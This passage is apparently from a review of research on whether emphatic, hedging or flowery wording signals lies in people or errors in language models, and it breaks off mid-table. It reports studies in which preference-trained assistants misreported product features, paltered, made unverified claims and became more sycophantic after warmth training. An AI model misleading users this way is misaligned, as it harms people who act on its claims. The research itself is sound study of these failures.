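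Few of the experiments gave liars a strong motive to succeed, and Hauch notes that one study, which used statements from real criminal cases, was an exception to the result on tentative words. So the small differences in the table may not hold when a lie has serious consequences. Hauch is "rather skeptical" that computers can detect lies from such counts.

Executives who misreport their company's finances have plenty to lose. WVIA (2010), a public broadcaster, reports that Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron, assured employees shortly before its collapse that "our core businesses are extremely strong" and used "very" several times in the next few sentences. We remember this example because Enron failed, but many executives have described sound businesses the same way.

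Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, checked whether such language is more common among executives with something to hide. They collected 29,663 transcripts of the calls in which US companies discuss their quarterly results with investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct that quarter's accounts and there were signs of a serious problem. The strictest of their four definitions of "serious" required an enforcement release from the US financial regulator alleging fraud or a material misstatement. They assumed that chief executives and chief financial officers knew when the figures were false.

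A statistical model using 19 features of the executives' language separated deceptive calls from the rest with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.63 for chief executives and 0.58 to 0.67 for finance chiefs, depending on how deception was defined. The researchers tested the model on calls they had not used to fit it. It did at least as well as several established methods based on accounting figures, but this reflects the difficulty of spotting false accounts as much as the value of wording.

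Among chief executives, extremely positive words such as "fantastic" were one of the stronger signs of deception. Under the strictest definition of deception, 29 more of these words in a call of typical length multiplied the odds by 3.51. The average call contained only 21 such words, so adding 29 would more than double the usual number. Spread evenly, the increase in the odds is about 4% per word. Only 1.6% of the chief executives' calls met the strictest definition, so one more "fantastic" would raise the estimated chance of deception from 1.6% to 1.7%, and ten more would raise it to 2.4%.

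The same words had no significant link with deception among finance chiefs, but deceptive finance chiefs used more certainty words and more tentative words under three of the four definitions. These results give some support to reading either overconfidence or evasiveness as a sign of deception.

The results for certainty words also changed before publication. In the working paper, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2010) reported that deceptive chief executives used fewer of them, but the published article shows no significant association under any definition. An effect that depends on details of the analysis is a poor basis for a general rule about confident language.

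Even the full set of 19 features would produce mostly false alarms. When Larcker and Zakolyukina flagged the most suspicious 10% of finance chiefs' calls, they caught 27% of the calls that were deceptive under the strictest definition. But fewer than 5% of the flagged calls were deceptive.

### How listeners respond

Listeners give emphasis and hedging more weight than they deserve as evidence. Much of the research on this began in the summer of 1974, when researchers recorded every criminal trial in a courthouse in Durham County, North Carolina. In *Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) used more than 150 hours of these recordings to describe how witnesses speak. They called one style "powerless" because of features such as hedges ("sort of"), hesitations ("um"), very polite forms and answers that rise in pitch like questions. The style also includes intensifiers, which seem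 to weaken a speaker's authority in this setting.

In an experiment from the same research programme, Erickson, O'Barr and colleagues presented the same testimony in a powerful or a powerless style, and people found the witness more credible in the powerful one. Because the powerless version combined several features, the experiment can't show how much the intensifiers alone hurt credibility. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) tested two of the other features, hedges and hesitations, separately in a simulated trial. Witnesses who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and both features affected whether listeners thought the defendant was guilty. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the effect of hedges on a speaker's apparent authority varied with the speaker's expertise.

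The evidence on intensifiers alone is mixed. Long and Christensen cite two surveys in which appellate judges said they found briefs with intensifiers annoying and less persuasive. Long and Christensen also reviewed studies in which intensifiers had no effect on a writer's credibility or improved it.

Investors don't seem to discount emphasis either. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, describes research by Khrystyna Bochkay, Jeffrey Hales and Sudheer Chava on extreme language in earnings calls. A 1.33% increase in extremely optimistic words went with about 6% more trading in the company's shares and a 0.63% rise in their price over three days, after allowing for the financial results and the general tone. Investors may have overreacted to the language, or the executives may have had good news that wasn't yet in the figures.

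Jurors who trust a witness less for saying "perhaps" are penalising a kind of word that, in Hauch's findings, truthful people used slightly more often than liars. Across more than 24,000 judgements in research that Hauch reviews, people told truth from lies only 54% of the time. In a later analysis, also in Hauch's review, Hartwig and Bond attribute this poor performance to the weakness of the signs themselves, rather than to people relying on the wrong ones. If they are right, teaching jurors which words to listen for would not help much.

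Listeners judge confident speakers better when they can find out whether the speakers were right. In two experiments reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about that point than when the witness had been unsure. After a mistake, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one. People apparently judged witnesses by how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

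That correction works only if the wording commits the speaker to a level of confidence. A witness who says "I'm certain the car was red" loses credibility when the car turns out to be blue. "The car was genuinely red" is just as false, but "genuinely" doesn't make clear how confident the witness was. Listeners may therefore find it harder to learn from experience how much weight to give an intensifier.

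### From people to models

When human emphasis is informative, it is because the speaker's situation has changed. Kennedy wrote differently when he was outvoted, and an executive may say "fantastic" more often when there are losses to hide. Readers can learn from the change even if the word itself means nothing. If a model writes "genuinely" as often in its good answers as in its bad ones, readers have no such change to learn from. The word may be there only because training rewarded it, so it need not be a sign of hidden doubt or a losing case.

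A model could still inherit a weak version of the human pattern from the text it learned from, but preference training could make a phrase so common that it almost stops being a useful warning of error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model uses a phrase in 3% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Seeing the phrase then multiplies the odds of error by 1.5, close to the ratio between dissents and majority opinions. If preference training then rewards the phrase equally in all answers, with the same score gap of 0.1 and penalty of 0.02 that turned 1% into 60% in the earlier example, the phrase would appear in 82% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones. Seeing it would then multiply the odds of error by only 1.09.

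Preference training may not reward a phrase equally in all answers. When raters can easily check an answer, they will mostly choose the correct one, and wording won't matter much. When they can't, they may choose whichever answer sounds more convincing. Training would then reward emphasis most where the evidence is thin, and a model could learn to use it most there. The result could look much like a lawyer's "clearly" in a losing brief, without anyone intending it or the model feeling defensive.

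The formula for the effect of training shows how large the difference might be. Suppose a phrase starts out in 10% of the answers raters can check and 10% of those they can't, and the penalty is 0.1. If the phrase adds 0.05 to an answer's score in the first group and 0.15 in the second, its share rises to 15% in the first and 33% in the second. A small difference in how raters score the phrase makes it more than twice as common in the answers where they are least able to catch a mistake.

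For this to happen, the model must be able to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The subject of a question may often be enough, since raters can check arithmetic more easily than a prediction about the economy. But then the phrase would mark only the type of question and would not show which of two answers to the same question is wrong. For the phrase to warn of a wrong answer, the model would also have to use more emphasis when its grounds for an answer were weak. That is possible in principle, because the probabilities a model assigns to its answers carry some information about whether they are right.

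The reply therefore describes how training could plausibly recreate the human link, but research on lawyers and liars can't show that training has done so. Researchers could test the first step by checking whether emphatic wording raises a reward model's scores more on questions that raters struggle to verify. They could then test the remaining steps by comparing right and wrong answers to the same questions.

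## Do certainty phrases in an answer track whether it is right?

The wording of a model's answer is some evidence of whether the answer is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on the model, the subject and whether the user asked for a sign of confidence. Hedges tend to indicate wrong answers more reliably than certainty phrases indicate right ones.

### Marker accuracy

A phrase's *marker accuracy* is the share of right answers among all the answers in which a model uses it. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, which calls this measure "marker confidence", writes it as:

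Conf(W, D, M) = (1 ÷ |Q_W|) × Σ I(M(q)), summed over every question q in Q_W

W is the phrase, D is the set of questions and M is the model. Q_W is the set of questions that the model answered using the phrase, and I is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and got 20 of them right, a marker accuracy of 64.5%. With only 31 answers, the long-run figure could plausibly be from 48% to 81%.

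The formula names the question set because the same phrase can be a good guide on one set and useless on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 200 science questions and 200 law questions:

| Questions | Phrase | Answers | Right | Marker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | "I'm certain" | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Science | "probably" | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Law | "I'm certain" | 100 | 55 | 55% |
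| Law | "probably" | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Treating "probably" as more suspect than "I'm certain" gives an AUROC of 0.70 on the science questions and 0.50, the same as guessing, on the law questions. A reader who had learned from the science answers that those with "I'm certain" are right 90% of the time would overestimate the accuracy of law answers with that phrase by 35 percentage points. Pooling the two subjects gives an accuracy of 72.5% for "I'm certain" and 57.5% for "probably", which doesn't match the accuracy in either subject.

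### How well a phrase's accuracy carries over

The 2025 study tested seven models for this problem: Llama 3.1, Mistral, three sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Its seven question sets covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, medicine, law and a mixture of subjects. The prompt told each model to answer briefly and include exactly one phrase showing its confidence. The researchers measured how often answers with each phrase were correct on one batch of questions, then used those rates to predict the model's accuracy on another batch. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

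They used seven measures. Three of them are calibration errors, meaning the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Measure | What it shows | Average for the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| I-AvgECE | Calibration error when both batches come from the same question set | 8.2 points |
| C-AvgECE | Calibration error when the batches come from different sets | 17.7 points |
| NumECE | Calibration error of the numerical confidence | 16.6 points |
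| C-AvgCV | How much one phrase's accuracy varies between sets | 23% of its mean |
| I-AvgCV | How much accuracy varies between phrases within a set | 20% of the mean |
| MRC | Whether phrases keep the same order of accuracy between sets (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation) | 0.21 |
| MAC | Whether a phrase's accuracy rises and falls with the model's overall accuracy (1 is perfectly in step) | 0.76 |

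Within one question set, the phrases were better calibrated than the numbers for six of the seven models. Across sets, the phrases' calibration error more than doubled on average, and the numbers were better calibrated for six of the seven models. GPT-4o's error with phrases rose only from 8.6 to 11.8 points, while Mistral's rose from 10.6 to 24.8.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. If a model is right 80% of the time on one set and 60% on another, figures taken from the first set will be too high for the second. The correlation of 0.76 suggests that this explains much of the problem. A user could correct for it by lowering every figure together if the phrases stayed in the same order, but they mostly didn't (the rank correlation was 0.21). Even within mathematics, the ranking of phrases on an easy set of problems correlated only weakly with the ranking on a harder set, at 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B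 and 0.26 for Mistral.

Rare phrases make these measures noisy, since a phrase that appears ten times has a margin of error of about 23 points. Among phrases that appeared at least 100 times, the average rank correlation was still 0.21. The same phrase's accuracy still varied by 24% between question sets, but the variation between phrases within a set fell to 12%. By this measure, the choice of question set mattered about twice as much as the choice of phrase. This fits the earlier warning about difficulty, because a user would often learn more from knowing how hard the question is than from seeing "I'm certain" in the answer.

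Models with higher overall accuracy kept their certainty phrases in a more consistent order (a correlation of 0.75, though across only seven models). Even in-domain results were worse when the questions were more varied, with an average error of 6.3 points on a medical set and 16.0 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. People who use one chatbot for recipes, tax and homework ask a mix of questions more like MMLU's.

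A model can also use a phrase consistently but in a way that would mislead an ordinary reader. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared two ways of turning phrases into numbers. One used a table, drawn from psychology research, of the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases. The other used values fitted to each model's own record of right and wrong answers. The researchers prompted the models to express uncertainty and gave them a list of phrases to draw on.

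On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human table gave an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-4o. A figure below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to sound surer than the right ones. Fitted values raised it to about 0.6. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the fitted values for GPT-4o included these:

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Value people give it |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.00 | 0.92 |
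| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

"I think" was a slightly better sign of a correct answer than "almost certain", and a far better one than "very likely". The exact values may be unreliable because the researchers fitted them with only 300 questions from each set. Several phrases ended up with identical values, so some probably rest on very few answers. The values don't show that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely".

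Even fitted values gave only a moderate signal, with an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o on SciQ and 0.57 on TriviaQA. Values fitted to one model's SciQ answers worked fairly well on other models' SciQ answers, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72. So models seem to use these phrases in somewhat similar ways, even if they use them differently than people do.

### Accuracy and internal confidence

A certainty phrase can fail in two ways. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 20 attempts out of 20 and writes "I'm certain it's Sydney". The phrase matches the model's consistency, but the answer is wrong. The problem is in what the model has learned, and better wording would help only if the model had some other sign that it might be mistaken. Now suppose another model answers Sydney in 8 attempts and Canberra in 12, but writes "I'm certain" every time. The split in its answers is a sign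 that any one of them may be wrong, and the wording hides that.

Marker accuracy measures how well a phrase matches the facts. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) instead tested how well it matches the model's internal confidence. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3, on 11 question sets. They prompted each model to give a short answer that conveyed its uncertainty, with at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence.

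For each answer, they had the model answer the same question 20 more times. Another language model judged whether each new answer supported a given sentence in the original. Internal confidence in the sentence was then:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers + half the unclear ones) ÷ 20

If 14 of the new answers agree with the sentence, 4 contradict it and 2 are unclear, the internal confidence is 1 − 5 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Averaging this figure over every sentence in which a model uses "probably" gives that model's internal confidence for the word on that question set.

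The results resemble those for accuracy. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict internal confidence on new questions from the same set, the typical error across the 13 models was about 12 points. On questions from a different set it was about 20 points. Their figures for Qwen3-32B show how far a phrase can shift:

| Phrase | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | PopQA (facts about people and works) | MMLU | SciQ |
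|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-32B was much more consistent when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" in answer to a hard factual question. Still, "probably" went with higher confidence than "possibly" on all 11 question sets. The choice of word could therefore help a reader compare two answers on the same subject, but it could easily mislead someone comparing answers on different subjects.

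Much of the consistency in how the models ranked their phrases came from whether they hedged at all, and less came from which hedge they chose. When Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase of its own, the average rank correlation between question sets was 0.73. When they removed this category, the average fell to 0.39. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03.

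Larger models in the same family generally had smaller errors, but their phrases were not more distinct from one another. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had "excellent self-awareness" of their confidence, the phrases became less distinct in all four. In Llama 3.1, the variation between phrases fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

Agreement between repeated answers is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can repeat a common misconception every time. The method for finding certainty phrases also has flaws. In one GPT-5 example, it counted "often" as a hedge in a sentence about cold oceans, where the word describes frequency. Liu and Cohan switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the results may not apply to answers written after long reasoning.

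### Older models and their training

The concern about overconfident wording goes back to models that are now obsolete. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to prompts and measured how well models answered. High-certainty phrases lowered accuracy by 7% compared with low-certainty ones. The models may have been imitating a popular set of training data, in which text from question-and-answer websites tended to express certainty in the questions and uncertainty in the answers.

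This experiment changed what the models read, so it can't show whether a certainty phrase that a model writes itself is a sign that its answer is wrong. It does raise the possibility that such a phrase can cause errors. The words a model has already written affect what it writes next, so opening with "I'm certain it's" could affect the answer that follows, though the experiment did not test this.

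In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts. The models almost never gave a sign of confidence or an explanation unless the prompt asked for one. When asked, most of them used certainty phrases more often than hedges. Answers with certainty phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges and 25% for random guessing.

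Certainty phrases were a mildly good sign in this study, although 47% is an alarming error rate for answers that sound certain. Zhou and colleagues report that 20% of all answers and 17% of wrong answers contained one, which implies that about 55% of all answers were wrong. On those figures, seeing a certainty phrase multiplied the odds of error by about 0.7, and seeing a hedge multiplied them by about 1.7. Pooling all nine models may exaggerate the link. The smaller Llama 2 and Claude models used more hedges than certainty phrases, so a hedge may partly have indicated a weaker model.

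Zhou and colleagues then traced the models' tendency to express certainty to preference training. Base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families wrote more hedges than certainty phrases, and the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. In the comparisons used to train an open reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones, and certainty phrases appeared in 2.9% and 2.7%. Annotators therefore preferred plain statements and disliked hedges, but had no special liking for phrases like "I'm certain".

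The reward model had a much stronger preference. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, certainty phrases 0.8 and hedges −1.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with those scores would choose a certainty phrase over a hedge 94% of the time, whereas annotators chose hedged texts only 8% less often than texts with certainty phrases. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a slight human preference, which is also how a word can become a tic. However, the test used only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, and scores for complete answers might differ less.

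If training mainly punishes hedges, a model can become overconfident by stating its guesses plainly, without using more certainty phrases. Counting words such as "clearly" and "definitely" would miss this overconfidence. Readers are unlikely to notice it either, since people in the same research trusted plain statements about as much as emphatic ones.

### What newer models changed

The normal wording of newer models often leaves out information they have about their own uncertainty. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' ordinary answers with the answers they gave when prompted to hedge if unsure. To score the wording, the researchers collected people's ratings of thousands of sentences and trained a small model to predict those ratings. "I guess it was 1994" gets a low score, and "It was 1994" gets a high one.

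On SimpleQA, the prompt improved the AUROC of all ten models they tested, from an average of 0.56 to 0.68. Five of them show the range:

| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 54 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 48 points | 34 points |
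| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70 points | 43 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 58 points | 43 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 47 points | 47 points |

Under the ordinary prompt, which is closest to what most users see, several models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. One instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's wording a good guide to whether its answers were right, but it barely helped GPT-5. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made its wording a better guide under both prompts.

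Some of the improvement may come from refusals. Tao and colleagues counted answers such as "I don't know" as zero confidence when they calculated the AUROC, so a model that refused more of the questions it would have got wrong would score better, even if the hedges in its other answers were no more informative.

They also tried to train a model to hedge informatively by default. They asked Qwen3-8B each of 200 questions ten times and sorted the questions into five levels by how much its answers agreed. Other models then wrote sentences expressing the matching level of confidence, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these examples. On new SimpleQA questions, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, less than the 0.66 that the hedging prompt achieved without training. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, fine-tuning raised it from 0.50 to 0.73, well above the prompt's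 0.57.

The training examples taught the model to match its wording to its internal confidence, and the wording also became a better guide to accuracy, so the two standards are connected at least for this model. But after fine-tuning, its calibration error on SimpleQA was 76 points, so it still sounded far too sure on hard questions.

Asking models to express confidence in words can worsen their calibration. Terranova and colleagues compared the probabilities that 23 open models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. When the models only had to pick an option, the average calibration error of these probabilities was 11 points. It rose to 28 points when a prompt with five examples asked the models to word the answer with suitable confidence. The wording was sometimes too confident and sometimes too cautious. Some answers expressed less than 25% confidence in a choice among four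 options, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

The same researchers found that a phrase can convey different levels of confidence in different languages. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other six languages did, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the weakest hedges. Models' confidence was best calibrated in English, so how often English answers with a given phrase are right is probably a poor guide to accuracy in other languages.

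Newer models can produce more useful hedges than 2023 models, particularly when asked, and larger ones tend to use them more consistently. The default wording of newer models has improved less. The newest models in these studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, and later models may do better.

### Why hedges are more informative

Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of error differed more with the presence of a hedge than with the presence of a certainty phrase. The results on internal confidence also suggest that the main signal is whether the model hedges at all. Liu and Cohan propose that models may use high-confidence phrases automatically, whatever their actual confidence, while low-confidence phrases reflect more deliberate hedging.

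Preference training is a plausible reason. If training penalises hedges, a model will tend to hedge only when something in the question or its own uncertainty outweighs the penalty. Training penalises certainty phrases less, so they can appear almost anywhere. They also add less, because a plain statement already sounds confident. Like the rare phrase in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a hedge would then be a useful warning when it appears but would be missing from most wrong answers.

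The evidence for this asymmetry is still thin. Liu and Cohan searched for expressions of uncertainty, so their method covers few certainty phrases. Duan and colleagues found that "absolutely certain" was an excellent sign that GPT-4o's science answers were right, so certainty phrases can be informative too. Most of these experiments also asked models to express their confidence. A model that writes "clearly" without being asked may do so for unrelated reasons, such as its raters' preference for that style.

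Hedges also indicate something different in models' answers than in the research on lying, where truthful people hedged slightly more than liars. A model that hedges is more often like an honest witness with a poor memory, so its "I think" is a reason to check the answer.

### Words such as "genuinely" and "honestly"

None of the results above are about words that claim sincerity, such as "genuinely", "honestly" or "truly". The list of boosters in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* doesn't include these three. Liu and Cohan's instructions for finding phrases cover only expressions of uncertainty, so these words would normally be left out there too.

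The results for certainty phrases don't readily apply to sincerity words such as "genuinely". Because "genuinely" states no level of confidence, the training that Tao and colleagues used wouldn't teach a model to use it more in right answers than in wrong ones. Answers containing the word could still be right more or less often than other answers, for example if a model used it more on difficult questions or when reassuring a user who was mistaken.

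Researchers could measure this by running the fair test described earlier on answers to prompts that don't ask for any sign of confidence. The effect is probably small, so they would need many answers. A simple comparison would need about 1,100 answers with the word and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%.

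## Do stock phrases and empty emphasis mark less truthful answers?

Stock phrases and empty emphasis are weak evidence that a particular answer is false. But some of the training that makes them more common also makes models less truthful, so readers may be right to treat them as a warning about the training. Such phrases state no level of confidence, so researchers have studied them by asking readers what bothers them, measuring what happens to people who rely on flowery answers, and training models to use more or less of this wording.

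### What readers mean by "slop"

Readers often call such writing "slop", which can mean tiresome style, unreliable content or both. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields including writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the term. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors, seven mentioned repetition and only three mentioned tone.

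The researchers derived seven categories of problems from these definitions: irrelevance, low density (little substance for the length), factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Structure includes repetition and formulaic templates, and tone includes verbosity and needlessly complex words, so most verbal tics would fall into one of these two categories.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the articles and models wrote the others, sometimes with instructions to avoid the obvious signs of AI writing. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, wrote the answers. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop, then highlighted any passages with one of the seven problems.

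The editors called about a third of the texts slop, but rarely the same ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. They agreed more on the news articles, where they also tended to highlight the same passages, with overlaps of 64% to 80%. So they mostly noticed the same flaws but disagreed about whether those flaws made the whole text slop.

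This disagreement limits how closely verdicts of "slop" can track errors. A false statement is false for every reader, so if all three editors' verdicts had closely tracked errors, the editors would have mostly agreed. A weak link is still possible, because if each editor's verdicts had a correlation of 0.3 with errors and the editors had nothing else in common, their verdicts would correlate with one another at only 0.09.

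Shaib and colleagues next tested which of the seven problems predicted the verdict. All of them did when the researchers pooled the news articles with the answers to search queries, and irrelevance, low density and tone were the strongest predictors by small margins. Factual errors were not a significant predictor in the articles alone, but they and poor structure were the best predictors in the search answers. Those answers averaged 55 words, compared with 871 for the articles, so they had little room for padding or digression.

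The editors' labels on the search answers can't show whether formulaic answers are less accurate. Formulaic structure and factual errors could each lead an editor to call an answer slop without appearing in the same answer. Even if they did appear together, the same editors marked both style and errors after deciding whether the text was slop, and an editor who already disliked an answer may have looked harder for mistakes in it.

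Syntax predicted the editors' verdicts better than vocabulary did. A statistical model that used only syntactic features, such as how deeply clauses are nested and how many noun phrases a text contains, had an AUROC of 0.64 or 0.68, depending on the method. A count of words such as "delve" may therefore miss much of what irritates readers. Language models were poor substitutes for the editors. GPT-5 had the same written guide but called only 8% of the texts slop, and it agreed with the editors no more than would be expected by chance.

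### Empty rhetoric in a shopping assistant

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the question more directly by testing whether people who rely on flowery answers end up worse off. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

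To measure this indifference, the researchers compared what a model claims with the probability it assigns to the claim internally. They obtained that probability by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of the first token, or piece of text, in its reply. Their Bullshit Index is:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (average probability for claims of "true" − average probability for claims of "false") ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

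Here σ is the standard deviation of the internal probabilities, q is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between the probabilities and the claims.

In an invented example, a model calls half of a set of statements true. Its internal probability averages 0.80 for those statements and 0.30 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across all of them. Then r is 0.83 and the index is 0.17. After further training, the model calls 80% of the statements true, and the averages are 0.57 for those and 0.47 for the rest. Now r is 0.13 and the index is 0.87. The internal probabilities could be unchanged, but the claims now hardly depend on them.

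The index doesn't measure accuracy. A model whose claims match what its probabilities favour scores near 0 even when those claims are false. A model whose claims are always the opposite of what its probabilities favour also scores near 0, because the formula ignores the sign of r.

The main experiment simulated a marketplace in which an assistant helps a user choose among three products. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. In 1,200 scenarios, the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. In another 1,200 it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the remaining 1,200 it left that information out. Another language model then judged what the assistant had claimed.

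The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in these shares of scenarios:

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that the feature was present, but after RLHF it supported only 39%. A user who had learned to trust these claims from the earlier version would often be misled by the later one.

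The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. If so, the model's honesty suffered more than its reasoning, and a test of its knowledge could miss the damage.

The same training also changed the wording. The researchers tracked four kinds of misleading or empty language:

- *Empty rhetoric* is flowery language without substance, such as praising a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
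- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead, such as mentioning a fund's past returns but leaving out its risks.
- *Unverified claims* are assertions without evidence.

In the marketplace, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, weasel words by 26.8%, paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. All four also rose on BullshitEval, a broader set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, but by only about 8% to 10%.

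So far this fits the popular suspicion, since one round of training produced both more flourish and more false claims. To see which kinds of language did the harm, the researchers used a regression:

Y = β₀ + β_E·E + β_W·W + β_P·P + β_U·U + error

Y is how well the user's decision turned out. E, W, P and U record whether the answer contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims, respectively. Each β estimates how much Y changes when one of these is present and the other three stay the same.

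| Language in the answer | Effect before RLHF (standard error) | Effect after RLHF (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 (0.10) | 0.08 (0.03) |
| Weasel words | −0.15 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Paltering | −0.49 (0.06) | −0.89 (0.08) |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 (0.06) | −0.53 (0.07) |

Users did worse after answers with paltering or unverified claims, and RLHF nearly doubled the harm from paltering. Empty rhetoric did no detectable harm before or after RLHF, and if anything, users did slightly better when it was present. In a sales pitch, an unverified claim that a phone is waterproof is therefore more worrying than empty rhetoric, even if the claim is plainly worded.

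Weasel words stopped being harmful after RLHF. This may be because the trained assistant nearly always claimed that the product had the feature, so a vague answer was better than a false one. This explanation would fit the finding that hedges are often the more informative part of a model's wording, but the regression doesn't test it.

Empty rhetoric could still be a warning sign, because the regression compares answers that are alike in the other three respects, and a reader who notices only the rhetoric can't make that adjustment. If, to use invented figures, unverified claims appeared in 80% of flowery answers and 50% of plain ones, they would lower the average outcome of flowery answers by 0.16 relative to plain ones. Subtracting the small benefit of 0.08 from empty rhetoric would leave flowery answers 0.08 worse overall. The rhetoric would then weakly predict worse outcomes, even though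 it didn't cause them.

The labels are also uncertain. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled which answers contained each kind of language, and it matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. The human judges agreed only slightly with each other. Labelling errors tend to make real effects look smaller, so the study could have missed a modest effect of empty rhetoric, although the effects of paltering and unverified claims were large enough to detect.

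In the marketplace results, unsupported claims rose by 64 percentage points when the feature was unknown and by 56 when it was absent. This partly fits the idea that preference training rewards emphasis most where raters are least able to check an answer. But the figure for empty rhetoric combines all the scenarios, so we can't tell whether empty rhetoric also increased most where there was the least evidence.

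Telling GPT-4o mini to reason before answering the BullshitEval questions increased its use of empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. Empty rhetoric is therefore not a sign that a model answered without thinking.

### Training for warmth

The marketplace training rewarded user satisfaction, so it could have changed wording and honesty separately. A cleaner experiment would change only the style of the training examples and then check whether the model makes more mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came close to this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

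The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT answers from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Mistral Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the rewriting instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to offer "sincere reassurance", validate the user's feelings, use an inclusive "we" and limit filler such as "Oh" and "you know". The resulting style overlaps with the stock praise and sympathy that users complain about, but the experiment tested warmth as a whole and not any single phrase.

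The abstract puts the rise in error rates at 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages in the body of the paper are smaller:

| Test | Average rise in errors |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
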